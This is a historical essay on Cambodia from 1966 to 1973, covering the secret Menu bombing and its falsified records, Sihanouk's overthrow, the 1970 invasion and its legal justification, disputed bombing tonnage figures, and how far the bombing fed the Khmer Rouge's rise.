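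Legally, however, Cambodia had stopped behaving as a neutral by the end of 1966. The arms traffic is the strongest evidence, because the state took part in it and Sihanouk controlled it. The Cambodian army stored the weapons, protected the convoys and took a share, and the transport company belonged to a belligerent's army. Sihanouk suspended the shipments in May 1969 because he believed the Vietnamese were helping rebels in the northeast. The rice trade alone does not prove that Cambodia had abandoned neutrality, because the Hague rules tolerate private trade. The sanctuaries are harder to judge, because Cambodia's army was too weak to remove the troops and sometimes fought them.

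Even if Sihanouk also quietly allowed the Americans to pursue Vietnamese forces into Cambodia, he would still not have been neutral, because he would have been letting both sides fight on his territory. The policy made sense as a way to survive, but it relied on each side accepting what he allowed the other. It also weakened his protests against American attacks, because he publicly denied the Vietnamese presence that he acknowledged in private.

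During the dispute over Sihanoukville, one CIA analyst argued that any officially approved arms traffic, whatever its size, ended Cambodia's claim to neutrality. The agency did not have the records that proved such traffic until the summer of 1970, after Sihanouk had been deposed and American troops had invaded.

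## Bombing, coup and invasion in Cambodia, 1969–1973

### Operation Menu

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 and soon dropped the limits Lyndon Johnson had set for Cambodia. Johnson had allowed small reconnaissance raids across the border but refused to bomb the sanctuaries. In February the American commander in Vietnam, General Creighton Abrams, asked again for permission to attack them with B-52s. According to Jespersen, the main target was the Central Office for South Vietnam (COSVN), the headquarters from which Hanoi directed the war in the South.

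Nixon also wanted to advance the peace talks in Paris, which were getting nowhere. North Vietnam had launched an offensive soon after his inauguration. In an editorial note on the decision, the State Department quotes his recollection of telling his advisers on 16 March that only military action would move the talks. By Kissinger's account, Nixon had already decided to bomb and only pretended to be undecided. William Rogers, the secretary of state, objected because of the likely reaction at home. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, supported the bombing but did not want it to be secret. Afterwards Kissinger told Laird that the president had approved it, "something he cannot ever avow".

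On 18 March 1969, 48 B-52s bombed a base area in the Fish Hook, a part of Cambodia that juts into South Vietnam. The target was code-named Breakfast. Later targets were named Lunch, Dinner, Supper, Snack and Dessert, and the whole operation was called Menu. The bombers flew 3,875 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) over fourteen months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017). Omar (2016), in *An Analysis of U.S. Policy Towards Cambodia Between 1969-1973*, cites an earlier history's total of 108,835 tons of bombs.

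The first strike set off explosions several times larger than a normal bomb burst, so it had probably hit munitions. But COSVN survived, and Jespersen judges that the campaign did little to hamper North Vietnamese operations in South Vietnam. Jespersen, Owen and Kiernan also say that the bombing pushed Vietnamese units further into Cambodia. That may be true of some units, but there is little evidence of a large move before the coup of March 1970. *Overthrow of Prince Sihanouk* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1970) reports that the Viet Cong did not usually go more than two miles into Cambodia. The journalist T. D. Allman, quoted in Chomsky's *Cambodia* (1970), described tens of thousands of Vietnamese troops "lying low in the border regions".

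### The false records

Kissinger later said that the White House had meant to acknowledge the first strike as soon as Cambodia or North Vietnam protested, but neither did. Hanoi could hardly protest against attacks on troops it denied having in Cambodia. Because Sihanouk stayed silent, his attitude to the bombing is disputed. The secrecy therefore continued, and it depended on the following routine.

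1. Officers briefed the B-52 crews on Guam for a strike in South Vietnam. The division commander privately told the pilots and navigators that they would receive new directions in flight, but the rest of each crew did not know.
2. In the afternoon a courier brought the real targets in a plain envelope to Major Hal Knight, who supervised the radar crews at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam.
3. That night Knight's crews guided the bombers over the border and told them where to release their bombs.
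4. Knight then burned every piece of paper that showed the real coordinates. He filled in the strike report with the original targets in South Vietnam.

The Air Force could not leave the flights out of its records altogether, because it used its records of hours flown and bombs dropped to order fuel, munitions and spare parts. A few senior officials received accurate reports through separate channels, but the secretary of the Air Force did not.

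*The New York Times* reported the raids on 9 May 1969, but in little detail, and the story faded. Kissinger had the FBI tap the telephones of 17 officials to find the source. Knight, whose doubts about the false reports had damaged his career, left the Air Force and wrote to a senator in December 1972. The following March a Senate committee asked the Pentagon for its records of air operations in Cambodia. The reply listed no B-52 attacks before May 1970. In July 1973 General George Brown, who had commanded the air force in Vietnam, confirmed the bombing to the committee in a closed session, and the Pentagon then admitted it publicly.

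Laird and Kissinger both denied authorising any falsification. General Earle Wheeler, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that no one had intended to deceive, since the key people in the chain of command knew the truth. His argument does not apply to the Pentagon's reply of March 1973, which misled a committee that had asked for the facts.

### The overthrow of Sihanouk

Sihanouk left for medical treatment in France on 4 January 1970. His prime minister, Lon Nol, and the deputy premier, Prince Sirik Matak, ran the country in his absence. On 11 March about 10,000 demonstrators marched on the Phnom Penh embassies of North Vietnam and the Viet Cong's provisional government, and sacked both. Mobs then attacked the homes, shops and churches of Vietnamese residents. From Paris, Sihanouk claimed that his rivals had organised the attacks on the embassies to push Cambodia into the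 American camp.

On 13 March the government apologised for the damage to the embassies and demanded that all Vietnamese communist troops leave Cambodia by dawn on 15 March. The demand came closer to fulfilling a neutral state's duty than Sihanouk's bargain had. But to enforce it Lon Nol had about 38,000 soldiers, many badly equipped, against a Vietnamese force of about the same size. A force that large could not have left in under two days even if Hanoi had wanted it to. The three governments held talks on 16 March, apparently without result.

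Sihanouk had meanwhile flown to Moscow to ask for Soviet help in restraining Hanoi. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned that more "foul blows" at the Vietnamese would "inevitably mean war between Cambodia and Vietnam". Sihanouk passed this on by telegram on 17 March. The next day tanks surrounded the National Assembly in Phnom Penh, and the deputies voted 92 to 0 to remove him as head of state. Sihanouk heard the news from Kosygin shortly before leaving for Beijing.

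The new government told foreign embassies that Cambodia's "strict neutrality" had not changed. On 22 March Lon Nol asked for the return of the ICC, which Sihanouk had sent away the year before, and said he would appeal to the members of the 1954 Geneva Conference. On 25 March his government closed the port of Sihanoukville to arms for the Viet Cong. North Vietnam and the Viet Cong's provisional government withdrew their diplomats the same day. Lon Nol had abandoned the arrangement by which Vietnamese forces had left most of Cambodia alone, and his only replacement for it was an appeal to the ICC, an inspection body that had no troops.

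Attacks on Vietnamese civilians also spread. Phnom Penh radio announced on 19 March that rioters had sacked thousands of Vietnamese and Chinese homes in two provinces. Jespersen describes wholesale scapegoating of Cambodia's Vietnamese minority, which he puts at about 400,000.

Sihanouk first proposed a referendum on his removal, with troops from India, Canada and Poland to guarantee a fair vote. North Vietnam's prime minister, Pham Van Dong, reached Beijing on 21 March and began talks with him. On 23 March Sihanouk announced that he would form a government, a "National Liberation Army" and a united front to overthrow Lon Nol. Three days later Khieu Samphan and two other Khmer Rouge leaders declared their full support, although Sihanouk's army had been fighting their movement since 1968. There were riots against the coup in Kampong Cham, and the alliance let the Khmer Rouge use the name of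 a prince whom peasants still adored.

China waited before taking a side in public. Its press printed Sihanouk's statements in full but did not comment on events in Cambodia, and there was even a report that Beijing had sent Lon Nol a note of congratulation. China recognised Sihanouk's government in exile on 5 May, after the American invasion had begun, and North Vietnam did so the next day, but the Soviet Union withheld recognition.

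### Whether the United States was behind the coup

Sihanouk said on 12 March, before the coup, that he was certain the Cambodian right had been in contact with the Americans. A 1970 article in The New York Review of Books argued that American intelligence agencies had helped cause the crisis and then misreported it to Nixon. The most specific allegation came later from Samuel Thornton, a Navy yeoman who had worked with intelligence officers in Saigon. He described a plan, initially code-named "Dirty Tricks", to place Khmer mercenaries in the Cambodian army and have assassins disguised as Viet Cong kill Sihanouk. Sihanouk was not assassinated, and the story depends on Thornton's word.

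Washington had considered bribing Cambodian officials. According to a note to Kissinger's *Memo to Nixon From Kissinger CIA in Cambodia*, the White House committee on covert action decided in March 1969 against harassing the North Vietnamese in Cambodia, because the likely results did not justify the cost. Kissinger then passed on Nixon's request that the CIA look into using bribery to stop the arms traffic. The aim was to close a supply route, however, and bribing officials is a lesser step than overthrowing a government.

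Two documents suggest that the White House was not expecting the coup. On 6 March 1970 Karamessines (1970), in *Memorandum from the Deputy Director for Plans, Central Intelligence Agency*, updated Kissinger on an informal meeting he had agreed to hold with Sihanouk's ambassador to the United Nations. Sihanouk was pleased, and the ambassador spoke of wanting "friendly relations". Three weeks after the coup, in a briefing paper of 10 April listed in the Office of the Historian's *Vietnam, January 1969–July 1970*, a member of Kissinger's staff was still asking whether Lon Nol's government was solid enough to support. People who had planned the coup would probably have settled that question earlier. In *Implications for Cambodia of the Move Against Sihanouk*, written that March, the CIA also doubted that Cambodia would find a new formula for dealing with its problems.

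Cambodians had reasons of their own to remove Sihanouk. *The Coup* (2024), an online reprint of a chapter from William Shawcross's book *Sideshow*, points to the hostility of the urban elite, among others. Educated Cambodians resented the corruption and one-man rule, and Sirik Matak believed the French should have made him king in 1941 instead of his cousin Sihanouk. Jespersen finds the extent of American involvement unclear but says that Lon Nol and Sirik Matak were completely confident of American support. Their confidence may have come from contacts with individual American officers, or simply from knowing what Washington wanted. The evidence does not show that the White House directed the coup.

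### The invasion

Vietnamese communist forces attacked the Cambodian army in April and began moving west from the border. On 14 April Lon Nol appealed for unconditional aid from any country. Nixon was promoting "Vietnamization", the policy of handing the ground war to the South Vietnamese army, and on 20 April he announced that 150,000 more Americans would leave Vietnam within about a year. He feared that a communist victory in Cambodia would endanger the soldiers who remained. The first plan was for South Vietnamese troops to attack the sanctuaries alone, but Nixon added American units.

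Nixon announced the invasion on television on the evening of 30 April 1970. He said that American policy since 1954 had been "to scrupulously respect the neutrality of the Cambodian people", but American bombers had been attacking Cambodia for more than a year. Lon Nol had no warning of the operation. The senior American diplomat in Phnom Penh, who had learned of it from the radio, gave him his first official account.

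According to Omar, about 30,000 American soldiers took part in the invasion. The US government promised that they would go no further than 21.7 miles into Cambodia and leave by 30 June. In *Pressures on Hanoi*, Kissinger (1970) told Nixon on 19 May that the North Vietnamese had lost a lot of supplies and would need considerable time to replace them. He also warned that Hanoi still had the best army in Southeast Asia and that Lon Nol's government was very weak. The troops never found COSVN. Omar quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger, who wrote that the Vietnamese had largely left the sanctuaries before the invasion began, which would explain why the Americans captured more rice and ammunition than men.

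Congress reacted by prohibiting American ground troops in Cambodia in December 1970, but South Vietnamese units continued to operate there. The State Department had asked in a telegram of 21 May that no public limits be set on them, so that Hanoi would remain uncertain. After South Vietnamese troops captured the town of Kompong Speu, a Cambodian major complained that they had looted and said that people now feared them more than the Viet Cong.

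The invasion drove the Vietnamese communists away from the border and deeper into Cambodia. Lon Nol had already given them reason to move by closing their port and ordering them out, and they needed a new supply route from Laos through the northeast. The coup and the invasion came six weeks apart, so their effects are hard to separate. When Lon Nol proclaimed a republic in October 1970, Vietnamese and Cambodian communist forces already held about half the country.

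### Operation Freedom Deal

Nixon extended the air war before the ground troops had left. American aircraft were supposed to stay within 30 kilometres of the border until 21 May, when he lifted that limit and authorised attacks on troops and supplies that might threaten Americans in South Vietnam, with care to avoid heavily populated areas. The campaign was code-named Freedom Deal. Laird doubted that there were many worthwhile targets.

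On paper, the bombing zone covered the territory between the Mekong River and the Vietnamese border. Omar cites a count of 3,634 sorties outside the zone, 44 per cent of the total. That implies a total of only about 8,300, so the count must cover just the early part of the campaign. According to press reports, by August 1970 the aircraft were also directly supporting Lon Nol's soldiers in battle, which went beyond the announced purpose of protecting Americans.

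The bombing did not stop the Vietnamese from defeating Lon Nol's army. In October 1971 his troops fought their way north to relieve the city of Kompong Thom, and he declared a great victory. North Vietnamese forces then counterattacked and inflicted heavy losses. Most of the North Vietnamese left Cambodia in 1972 to fight in the spring offensive in South Vietnam. After that the war in Cambodia was mainly between Cambodians. The Khmer Rouge had about 50,000 soldiers by the end of the year.

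The Paris agreement of January 1973 set no date for the end of foreign military activity in Cambodia, and the United States resumed bombing there in February. According to Jespersen, the tonnage was 24,000 in March, 35,000 in April and 36,000 in May, compared with 37,000 in all of 1972. Aircraft were available because the bombing of Vietnam had stopped. The bombing of Laos had similarly increased after Johnson stopped bombing North Vietnam. *Electronic Records of the Air War Over Southeast Asia* (High, Curran and Robinson 2022, first published in 2014) finds that the bombing of one country in the region often rose as the bombing of another fell, and concludes that the supply of aircraft, as well as military need, influenced where the bombs fell.

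The justification for the bombing had also changed. The last American combat troops left South Vietnam in March 1973, so the bombing could no longer protect them. The administration now said it was needed to make Hanoi accept a cease-fire in Cambodia. Yet the Khmer Rouge did not take orders from Hanoi, and by June they were expelling their remaining Vietnamese advisers. The State Department's *Memorandum on Legal Authority to Continue U.S. Air Combat Operations in Cambodia* (1973) addressed the president's authority to continue the bombing. Congress wanted to cut off funding immediately but settled for a deadline six weeks away, and the bombing ended on 15 August 1973.

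### The legal argument for entering Cambodia

In a speech to New York lawyers in May 1970, John Stevenson, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the American answer to the question that the Hague convention had left open. Moore (1971), in *Legal Dimensions of the Decision to Intercede in Cambodia*, defended the invasion. The international lawyer Richard Falk attacked it in the same symposium, in *The Cambodian Operation and International Law* (1971). The American case had five premises:

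1. North Vietnam was carrying out an armed attack on South Vietnam, so South Vietnam and the United States could use force in collective self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.
2. North Vietnam was using Cambodian territory for that attack.
3. Cambodia was unable or unwilling to prevent this.
4. When a neutral is unable or unwilling to stop such use of its territory, the injured belligerent may enter and stop it.
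5. The operation was necessary and proportionate to the threat.

The facts about Cambodia were the easiest part of the argument to prove. Stevenson said that 150,000 enemy troops had passed through the country in five years, 60,000 of them in 1969. Lon Nol's ultimatum had failed, which showed that Cambodia could not remove them. The argument depends on the neutral's inability to remove enemy troops, so it did not require Cambodia to have done anything wrong.

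Moore relied on several standard legal works for the right to enter neutral territory, including one in which the Finnish jurist Erik Castrén allows a belligerent to drive out an enemy that has acquired "a permanent stronghold" there. Moore also cited the Greek port of Salonika, which the Allies occupied during the First World War while Greece was neutral. Germany bombarded it, and in 1927 an arbitral tribunal held that the occupation had entitled Germany to take defensive action on Greek soil. Falk found Stevenson's precedents weak because they were brief incidents or cases of hot pursuit, far smaller than the invasion of Cambodia. Salonika is a closer match, but it predates the UN Charter, which prohibits force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Falk doubted that an operation as large as the one in Cambodia could be lawful on any ground other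 than self-defence.

Falk therefore concentrated on whether this was self-defence. He noted that Stevenson had declined to reargue the legality of the Vietnam War but had then relied on that legality throughout. Falk compared this to excusing a burglar because he had persisted. He also cited scholars who held that a state has no right of self-defence when the attack is on another state. Moore had the stronger argument on that point, since NATO, the Warsaw Pact and many other alliances are based on the assumption that states may defend one another.

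Falk judged necessity by the test that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, set out in 1841, after British forces had destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in American territory. The need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The sanctuaries had existed for years, and ten days before the invasion Nixon had thought the war was going well enough to bring 150,000 men home. Nixon replied that the communist advance in April had created a new danger. This was a reasonable argument for acting against the advance, but it did not show that there was no time to go to the Security Council. Stevenson said only that soundings there had found little interest.

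Cambodian consent was another possible justification for the United States. On 5 May Lon Nol's government thanked Nixon for his help, and the next day its high command called the foreign troops "indispensable". Falk questioned whether such a new government could speak for Cambodia, citing Vidkun Quisling, who governed Norway for the Germans. The comparison is unfair because no foreign army had put Lon Nol in power. But his consent came days after the troops had crossed the border, so at most it could justify their staying.

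Falk also suggested that Stevenson's reasoning would permit a Soviet air strike on American bases in countries such as Japan and Thailand. Moore replied that those countries had agreed to the bases, but his main objection was that the Charter treats aggression and defence differently. That objection persuades only someone who already accepts that North Vietnam was the aggressor, so the legal case for entering Cambodia was no stronger than the case for the war in Vietnam.

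### Secret bombing and the law

The State Department had to establish all five premises, so its critics needed to refute only one. Outsiders could at least examine the evidence about the invasion. The American ambassador to the UN wrote to the Security Council on 5 May 1970 that the operation was limited "in extent, purpose and time", but Falk cited journalists' reports of air strikes far beyond the announced limit to argue that it was not.

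Menu had the same military rationale, and it did target North Vietnamese bases. General Bruce Palmer, an American field commander in Vietnam, later called it "a perfectly legitimate wartime operation" that the military had to lie about. But Article 51 requires states to report measures of self-defence to the Security Council immediately, and the United States could not report bombing that it was hiding. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a missing report may be a sign that the state itself did not believe it was acting in self-defence. The secrecy also made it impossible to judge necessity and proportionality, since Knight had burned the papers showing the intended targets. Menu may have met some of the conditions, but the United States could not show this while it denied the bombing. Falk and Moore could not take Menu into account in their articles, because the government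 did not admit to it until two years after they were published.

After the war, the Justice Department cited Stevenson's speech in defence of attacks on enemies in neutral countries, according to the Cambodia Daily's *Bombing of Cambodia Cited to Defend US Drone Strikes*.

### How many tons

In his 1979 book, Shawcross gave a total of 539,129 tons of bombs dropped on Cambodia from 1969 to 1973, and Kiernan reached nearly the same figure in 1989. In 2000 the United States released its bombing data, and the *Phnom Penh Post* reported more than two million tons. Owen and Kiernan then analysed the same data, and in 2006 *The Cambodia Daily* reported their result as 2,756,941 tons in 230,516 sorties. They said this was more than the Allies dropped in all of the Second World War. They also found that the bombing began in 1965, though only 214 tons fell before 1969.

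| Year | Source | Tons |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Shawcross | 539,129 |
| 1989 | Kiernan | 539,000 |
| 2000 | *Phnom Penh Post* | more than 2 million |
| 2006 | Owen and Kiernan | 2,756,941 |
| 2010 | High's team | at least 472,313 |
| 2010 | Owen and Kiernan, corrected | about 500,000 |

Holly High, an anthropologist who studies Laos, found the mistake with two colleagues. They worked from the Pentagon's original files instead of the simplified extracts that earlier researchers had received for each country. In one database, CACTA, they had to multiply the number of bombs dropped by the weight of each bomb. The other, SEADAB, already gave the total weight of each load, but every weight ended in zero. Real bomb loads would not all be round numbers, so High concluded that the weights were all ten times too large. Her team divided them by ten, and the results matched published figures for other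 operations, including the bombing of North Vietnam at Christmas 1972. High, who had herself suggested 5.7 million tonnes for Laos in 2008, returned to the usual figure of about two million.

Owen and Kiernan corrected their own estimate in June 2010, but noted that the weights had been ten times too high while their total was only about five times too high. One possible explanation is that the error affected only SEADAB. If each database held about half of a true total of 500,000 tons, the error would turn SEADAB's 250,000 tons into 2.5 million and leave the other 250,000 unchanged, for a total of 2.75 million, which is very close to the figure they published. This explanation rests only on arithmetic. Confirming it would require the full database that High's team built, which Owen and Kiernan have asked them to release.

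In 2006, a simpler check could have raised doubts about the total of 2.7 million tons. Over the 53 months of the main bombing, it averages more than 50,000 tons a month. Jespersen gives only about 35,000 tons each for April and May 1973, when the bombing was especially intense, and 37,000 for all of 1972. Those figures may cover only B-52s, but smaller aircraft could hardly have made up the difference.

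The correction does not affect the 2006 article's count of bombing sites with an "unknown" target or none listed, because that count does not depend on the faulty weights. Owen and Kiernan found 11,818 such sites, about a tenth of the total, and called this bombing indiscriminate. But a clerk may have left the target blank even when the crew had one. High also warned that the databases have gaps and contain falsified records, and she suspected that they understate the bombing. The Menu reports placed strikes on Cambodia in South Vietnam, so those bombs may be listed under the wrong country.

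Many accounts still give a figure of 2.7 million tons of bombs. Owen and Kiernan had withdrawn that estimate and thanked High for her help four years before she and her colleagues published their 2014 article. The article nevertheless presented it as the two historians' current estimate, and High and her colleagues complained that it was becoming the "new normal".

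## The Khmer Rouge victory and how far the bombing caused it, 1970–1979

### How the movement grew

When Lon Nol overthrew Sihanouk in March 1970, the Khmer Rouge had bases in the northeast and northwest. Hanoi and Beijing had discouraged the Khmer Rouge revolt for Sihanouk's sake, but after the coup they had no reason to hold it back. The Khmer Rouge had no strong ally while Sihanouk's neutrality lasted, although the policy had not kept foreign armies out of Cambodia.

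Lee (2019), in *Insurgency*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college, collects estimates of how many fighters they had:

| Date | Khmer Rouge fighters | American bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970 | 400–2,000 | Menu has ended and Freedom Deal is beginning |
| End of 1970 | 15,000 | Freedom Deal, mainly in the east |
| Start of 1973 | 50,000 | The heaviest bombing is about to begin |
| April 1975 | 68,000 | None since August 1973 |

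Estimates of Khmer Rouge strength are rough and vary. *Bombs Over Cambodia* (Owen and Kiernan, 2007) reports that Pol Pot later spoke of "fewer than five thousand poorly armed guerrillas" at the start. It puts the total at more than 200,000 by 1973, but that figure includes militia as well as regular troops.

The North Vietnamese army, estimated at 35,000 to 60,000 experienced soldiers in Cambodia in 1970, did most of the early fighting. While it was defeating Lon Nol's troops, the Khmer Rouge could recruit and train in the territory behind it. According to Lee, Hanoi gave the Khmer Rouge few weapons and preferred to lend them troops, which kept them dependent. But the Khmer Rouge tried to win over the Cambodians serving in Vietnamese units and to push the Vietnamese out, and in some places the two allies fought each other. By 1973 perhaps 5,000 North Vietnamese soldiers remained in Cambodia,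 and the Khmer Rouge could fight without them.

Sihanouk's call to overthrow Lon Nol gave the Khmer Rouge an appeal they had never had. During the riots in Kampong Cham, a crowd killed one of Lon Nol's brothers. The army fired on demonstrators there and elsewhere, and a woman from the south described tanks driving over people in a crowd and estimated that two or three hundred died. Many of the demonstrators had no interest in communism, but the resistance was now the only force fighting for Sihanouk. One party official later exaggerated in saying that "everyone joined", but the movement did grow from at most 2,000 fighters to 15,000 in the months after Sihanouk's call.

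By May 1970 some 150,000 people had volunteered to fight for Lon Nol's government, far more than it could arm or train. Lon Nol had a stroke in 1971, and his senior officers stole American aid while their soldiers went short of pay and food. The United States supplied $1.18 billion in military aid and $503 million in economic aid over five years, or nearly a million dollars a day. The rice harvest fell by four-fifths between 1969–70 and 1973–74, and food prices in Phnom Penh rose 24-fold between March 1970 and April 1974. The war caused much of this collapse, but corruption made it worse, and the shortages of food and pay weakened the army against the Khmer Rouge.

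China's part is harder to measure. It hosted Sihanouk's government in exile and recognised it diplomatically, which let the insurgents claim to be Cambodia's lawful government. It also sent weapons, but most of them travelled through North Vietnam's supply system, so Chinese help in the early years depended on Hanoi's cooperation.

In 1973 American bombing stopped a Khmer Rouge advance on Phnom Penh. After Congress ended the bombing that August, Lon Nol's army mostly stayed on the defensive around the capital and the provincial towns. An American estimate from that period put a quarter of the country's territory but 60 per cent of its people, many of them refugees, under government control. Early in 1975 the Khmer Rouge closed the Mekong to supply boats, and Phnom Penh came to depend on supplies flown in by American aircraft. Lon Nol left the country on 1 April, and the Khmer Rouge entered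 the city on 17 April.

### The case that the bombing brought them to power

In *Sideshow*, Shawcross blamed American policy as a whole: the secret bombing, the invasion and the support for Lon Nol. But he wrote that the effects of the bombing would probably never be accurately known. Kiernan, who interviewed many Cambodian survivors, went further and called the bombing "probably the most important single factor in Pol Pot's rise". Lee quotes both judgments.

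Much of the evidence comes from villagers. Kiernan reports in *Roots of Genocide* that more than 20 people died in the village of Chalong and that 70 of its inhabitants then joined the fight against Lon Nol. In Anlong Trea, bombs and napalm killed three people, and more than 60 joined the communist forces. Chhit Do, a former Khmer Rouge official, said that party workers took villagers to see the craters after a raid. He said people were so frightened that some wandered about mute for days, and that in this state they were ready to believe what the party told them and to send their children to fight.

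American officials reported much the same thing at the time. In May 1973 the CIA described a recruiting drive south of Phnom Penh that used B-52 damage as its main theme. Party workers told villagers that Lon Nol had requested the strikes and that only defeating him would stop them. According to the CIA, the campaign had recruited a number of young men and was effective among refugees and in bombed areas. A report to the US Army that summer found that civilians feared American air attacks far more than communist rockets. These documents are strong evidence because American agencies had no reason to invent a success for the Khmer Rouge.

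Kiernan also argues that the bombing helped Pol Pot against rivals within the resistance. Early in the war, Sihanouk's supporters, moderate communists and pro-Vietnamese communists outnumbered Pol Pot's group. In July and August 1973 B-52s carpet-bombed the southwest, and four of the six leaders of the party committee there lost their positions in purges in 1973 and 1974. Kiernan believes that anger over the bombing tipped the balance towards the extremists. This is possible, but by his own account the party had begun purging Sihanouk's supporters early in 1973, before the heaviest bombing in the southwest. The Vietnamese withdrawal is another explanation, because it left the pro-Vietnamese communists without protection.

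Owen and Kiernan made the boldest version of the case in The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, in 2006. They wrote that civilian casualties drove Cambodians to the insurgency and set in motion the 1970 coup, the rise of the Khmer Rouge and finally the genocide. The link to the coup is weak, because the bombing before it fell mainly on border bases, and Sihanouk's opponents in Phnom Penh had other grievances.

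### How many people the bombs killed

Kiernan estimated in 1989, from survivors' accounts, that the bombing killed between 50,000 and 150,000 people. Owen and Kiernan later suggested that the true number was surely higher, but they based that argument on the tonnage figure they later withdrew. In 2015 they stood by the original range, which did not depend on that figure.

According to the World Peace Foundation, a research institute at Tufts University, Kissinger cites an estimate of 50,000 from the Pentagon's historical office, which is the bottom of Kiernan's range. Their figures therefore differ by at most a factor of three.

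Estimates of deaths in the whole civil war set a rough limit on the number killed by bombing. Heuveline (2001), in *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, reports that studies of the population data put the war's death toll at about 300,000 or less. The World Peace Foundation favours about 250,000 violent deaths, following the researcher Bruce Sharp. If Sharp is right, 150,000 bombing deaths would be 60 per cent of the total, which seems high for a war with five years of ground fighting, shelling and massacres. But Sharp also explains that interviews may miss bombing deaths, because a bomb could kill a whole family and leave nobody to report it, and because the Khmer Rouge later killed many people in some of the most bombed areas.

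William Harben, head of the political section at the American embassy, recalled a night when a funeral procession walked into a bombing raid and hundreds of people died. In March 1973 refugees told news agency reporters that dozens of villages had been destroyed, and that up to half the people in some of them had been killed or maimed.

### Kissinger's answer

Kissinger blamed North Vietnam, writing in his memoirs, which Kiernan quotes, that Hanoi had "organized the Khmer Rouge long before any American bombs fell on Cambodian soil". He argued that a North Vietnamese offensive overran much of the country in 1970 and handed it to the Khmer Rouge, and that the United States used its aircraft to try to prevent this. He compared the charge that America had destabilised Cambodia to saying that Britain had destabilised Poland in 1939.

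Kissinger was right that the offensive was important. It began in April 1970, before the American invasion and most of the bombing, and Lon Nol's army never recovered the ground it lost. The Khmer Rouge could not have taken that ground by themselves at that point.

His argument was weaker where he treated the Khmer Rouge as Hanoi's creation, since Hanoi had opposed their revolt in 1968. Kissinger himself had been more careful during the war, noting in a 1974 cable that Cambodian communists in the southwest were in conflict with the Vietnamese, and that leaders such as Saloth Sar, Pol Pot's real name, were probably xenophobic towards them. North Vietnam's role therefore explains the movement's survival and spread from 1970 to 1972 much better than its victory in 1975, when the Khmer Rouge fought alone.

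The comparison with Poland also leaves out that the United States had been secretly bombing Cambodia for a year before the offensive, while Britain had not been bombing Poland before Germany invaded.

### What the timing cannot show

The bombing and the Khmer Rouge both grew between 1970 and 1973, but this could have happened even if the bombs had won the Khmer Rouge no recruits, because the Air Force sent more aircraft when the Khmer Rouge were advancing. Lee connects jumps in the tonnage in October 1971 and January 1972 with communist offensives, and the 1973 campaign was a response to the threat to Phnom Penh. The coup, Sihanouk's appeal, the Vietnamese offensive and the collapse of the rice harvest all fell in the same few years, so national totals cannot separate their effects from those of the bombing. Lee's thesis has this problem too, because Lee compares figures for bombs, crops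 and troops and concludes that all the suspected causes mattered.

The timing fits rather poorly with the claim that bombing made the Khmer Rouge grow. Nearly half of the tonnage fell in the last six months of the campaign, but by the estimates in Lee's thesis, the Khmer Rouge had reached almost three-quarters of their final strength before then. They grew fastest in 1970, when the coup and the Vietnamese offensive also contributed. This evidence is not conclusive, because the bombing of 1973 killed many Khmer Rouge soldiers, and the movement may have needed thousands of new recruits just to stay the same size.

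The villagers' testimony is better evidence, because it describes how a raid led people to join the Khmer Rouge. But it comes from places where people joined after a raid, and there is no matching count for villages that were not bombed. Other survivors fled. In a 1971 survey by Congress's auditors, 60 per cent of the Cambodian refugees interviewed gave bombing as their reason for leaving home. Many of them went to towns that Lon Nol held, where the Khmer Rouge could not easily recruit them.

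To measure the effect of bombing, researchers need to compare bombed villages with similar ones that were not bombed. Nobody has the records to do this for Cambodia, but two teams have done it for South Vietnam.

### An accidental experiment in South Vietnam

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2016) relies on a rounding step in how the United States chose targets for air strikes. American advisers regularly answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each South Vietnamese hamlet, a cluster of houses within a village. A computer turned the answers into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to a whole number, and combined them into one security rating from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Planners saw only this final rating, which was one factor they considered when assigning air strikes.

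Because of the rounding, two nearly identical hamlets could get different ratings. A score of 4.4999 became a 4, while 4.5001 became a 5, which could be enough to move a hamlet from A to B. The exact scores were never printed or saved, so nobody at the time could have known which hamlets were close to a threshold. Dell and Querubin recalculated them from surviving data tapes and documents they found at an army base.

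In the quarter after a rating, the share of months with a strike near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it, compared with an average of 28 per cent. There was no such gap in the quarters before the rating, or in 1969, when the system was on trial and planners did not receive the computer's ratings. The ratings also did not affect where ground troops went in the next quarter. Any later difference between the two groups of hamlets should therefore come from the bombing.

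From these differences Dell and Querubin estimated what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount over the rest of the American war:

| Outcome | Average across hamlets | Effect of bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 |
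| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 |
| People taking part in civic organisations | 29% | −13 |

The guerrilla squads consisted entirely of local people, so the first result is close to what Kiernan's witnesses described. The bombing also damaged the local government it was supposed to protect. This could lower a hamlet's security rating, which made further bombing more likely.

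These numbers involve considerable extrapolation. Being below a threshold raised a hamlet's bombing over the rest of the war by only 4.4 percentage points, while the average level was 26. The effects in the table are therefore about six times as large as the gaps that would appear between hamlets on either side of a threshold. The data on strikes also include artillery fire. The evidence that bombing helped the insurgents is much stronger than the evidence for how much it helped them.

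### A second study and a contrary case

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, studied about 10,000 South Vietnamese hamlets from July to December 1969. They began with a problem that also affects the Cambodian evidence, which is that the United States bombed places because the insurgents held them. Hamlets fully under Viet Cong control suffered about ten times as many strikes as those fully under government control.

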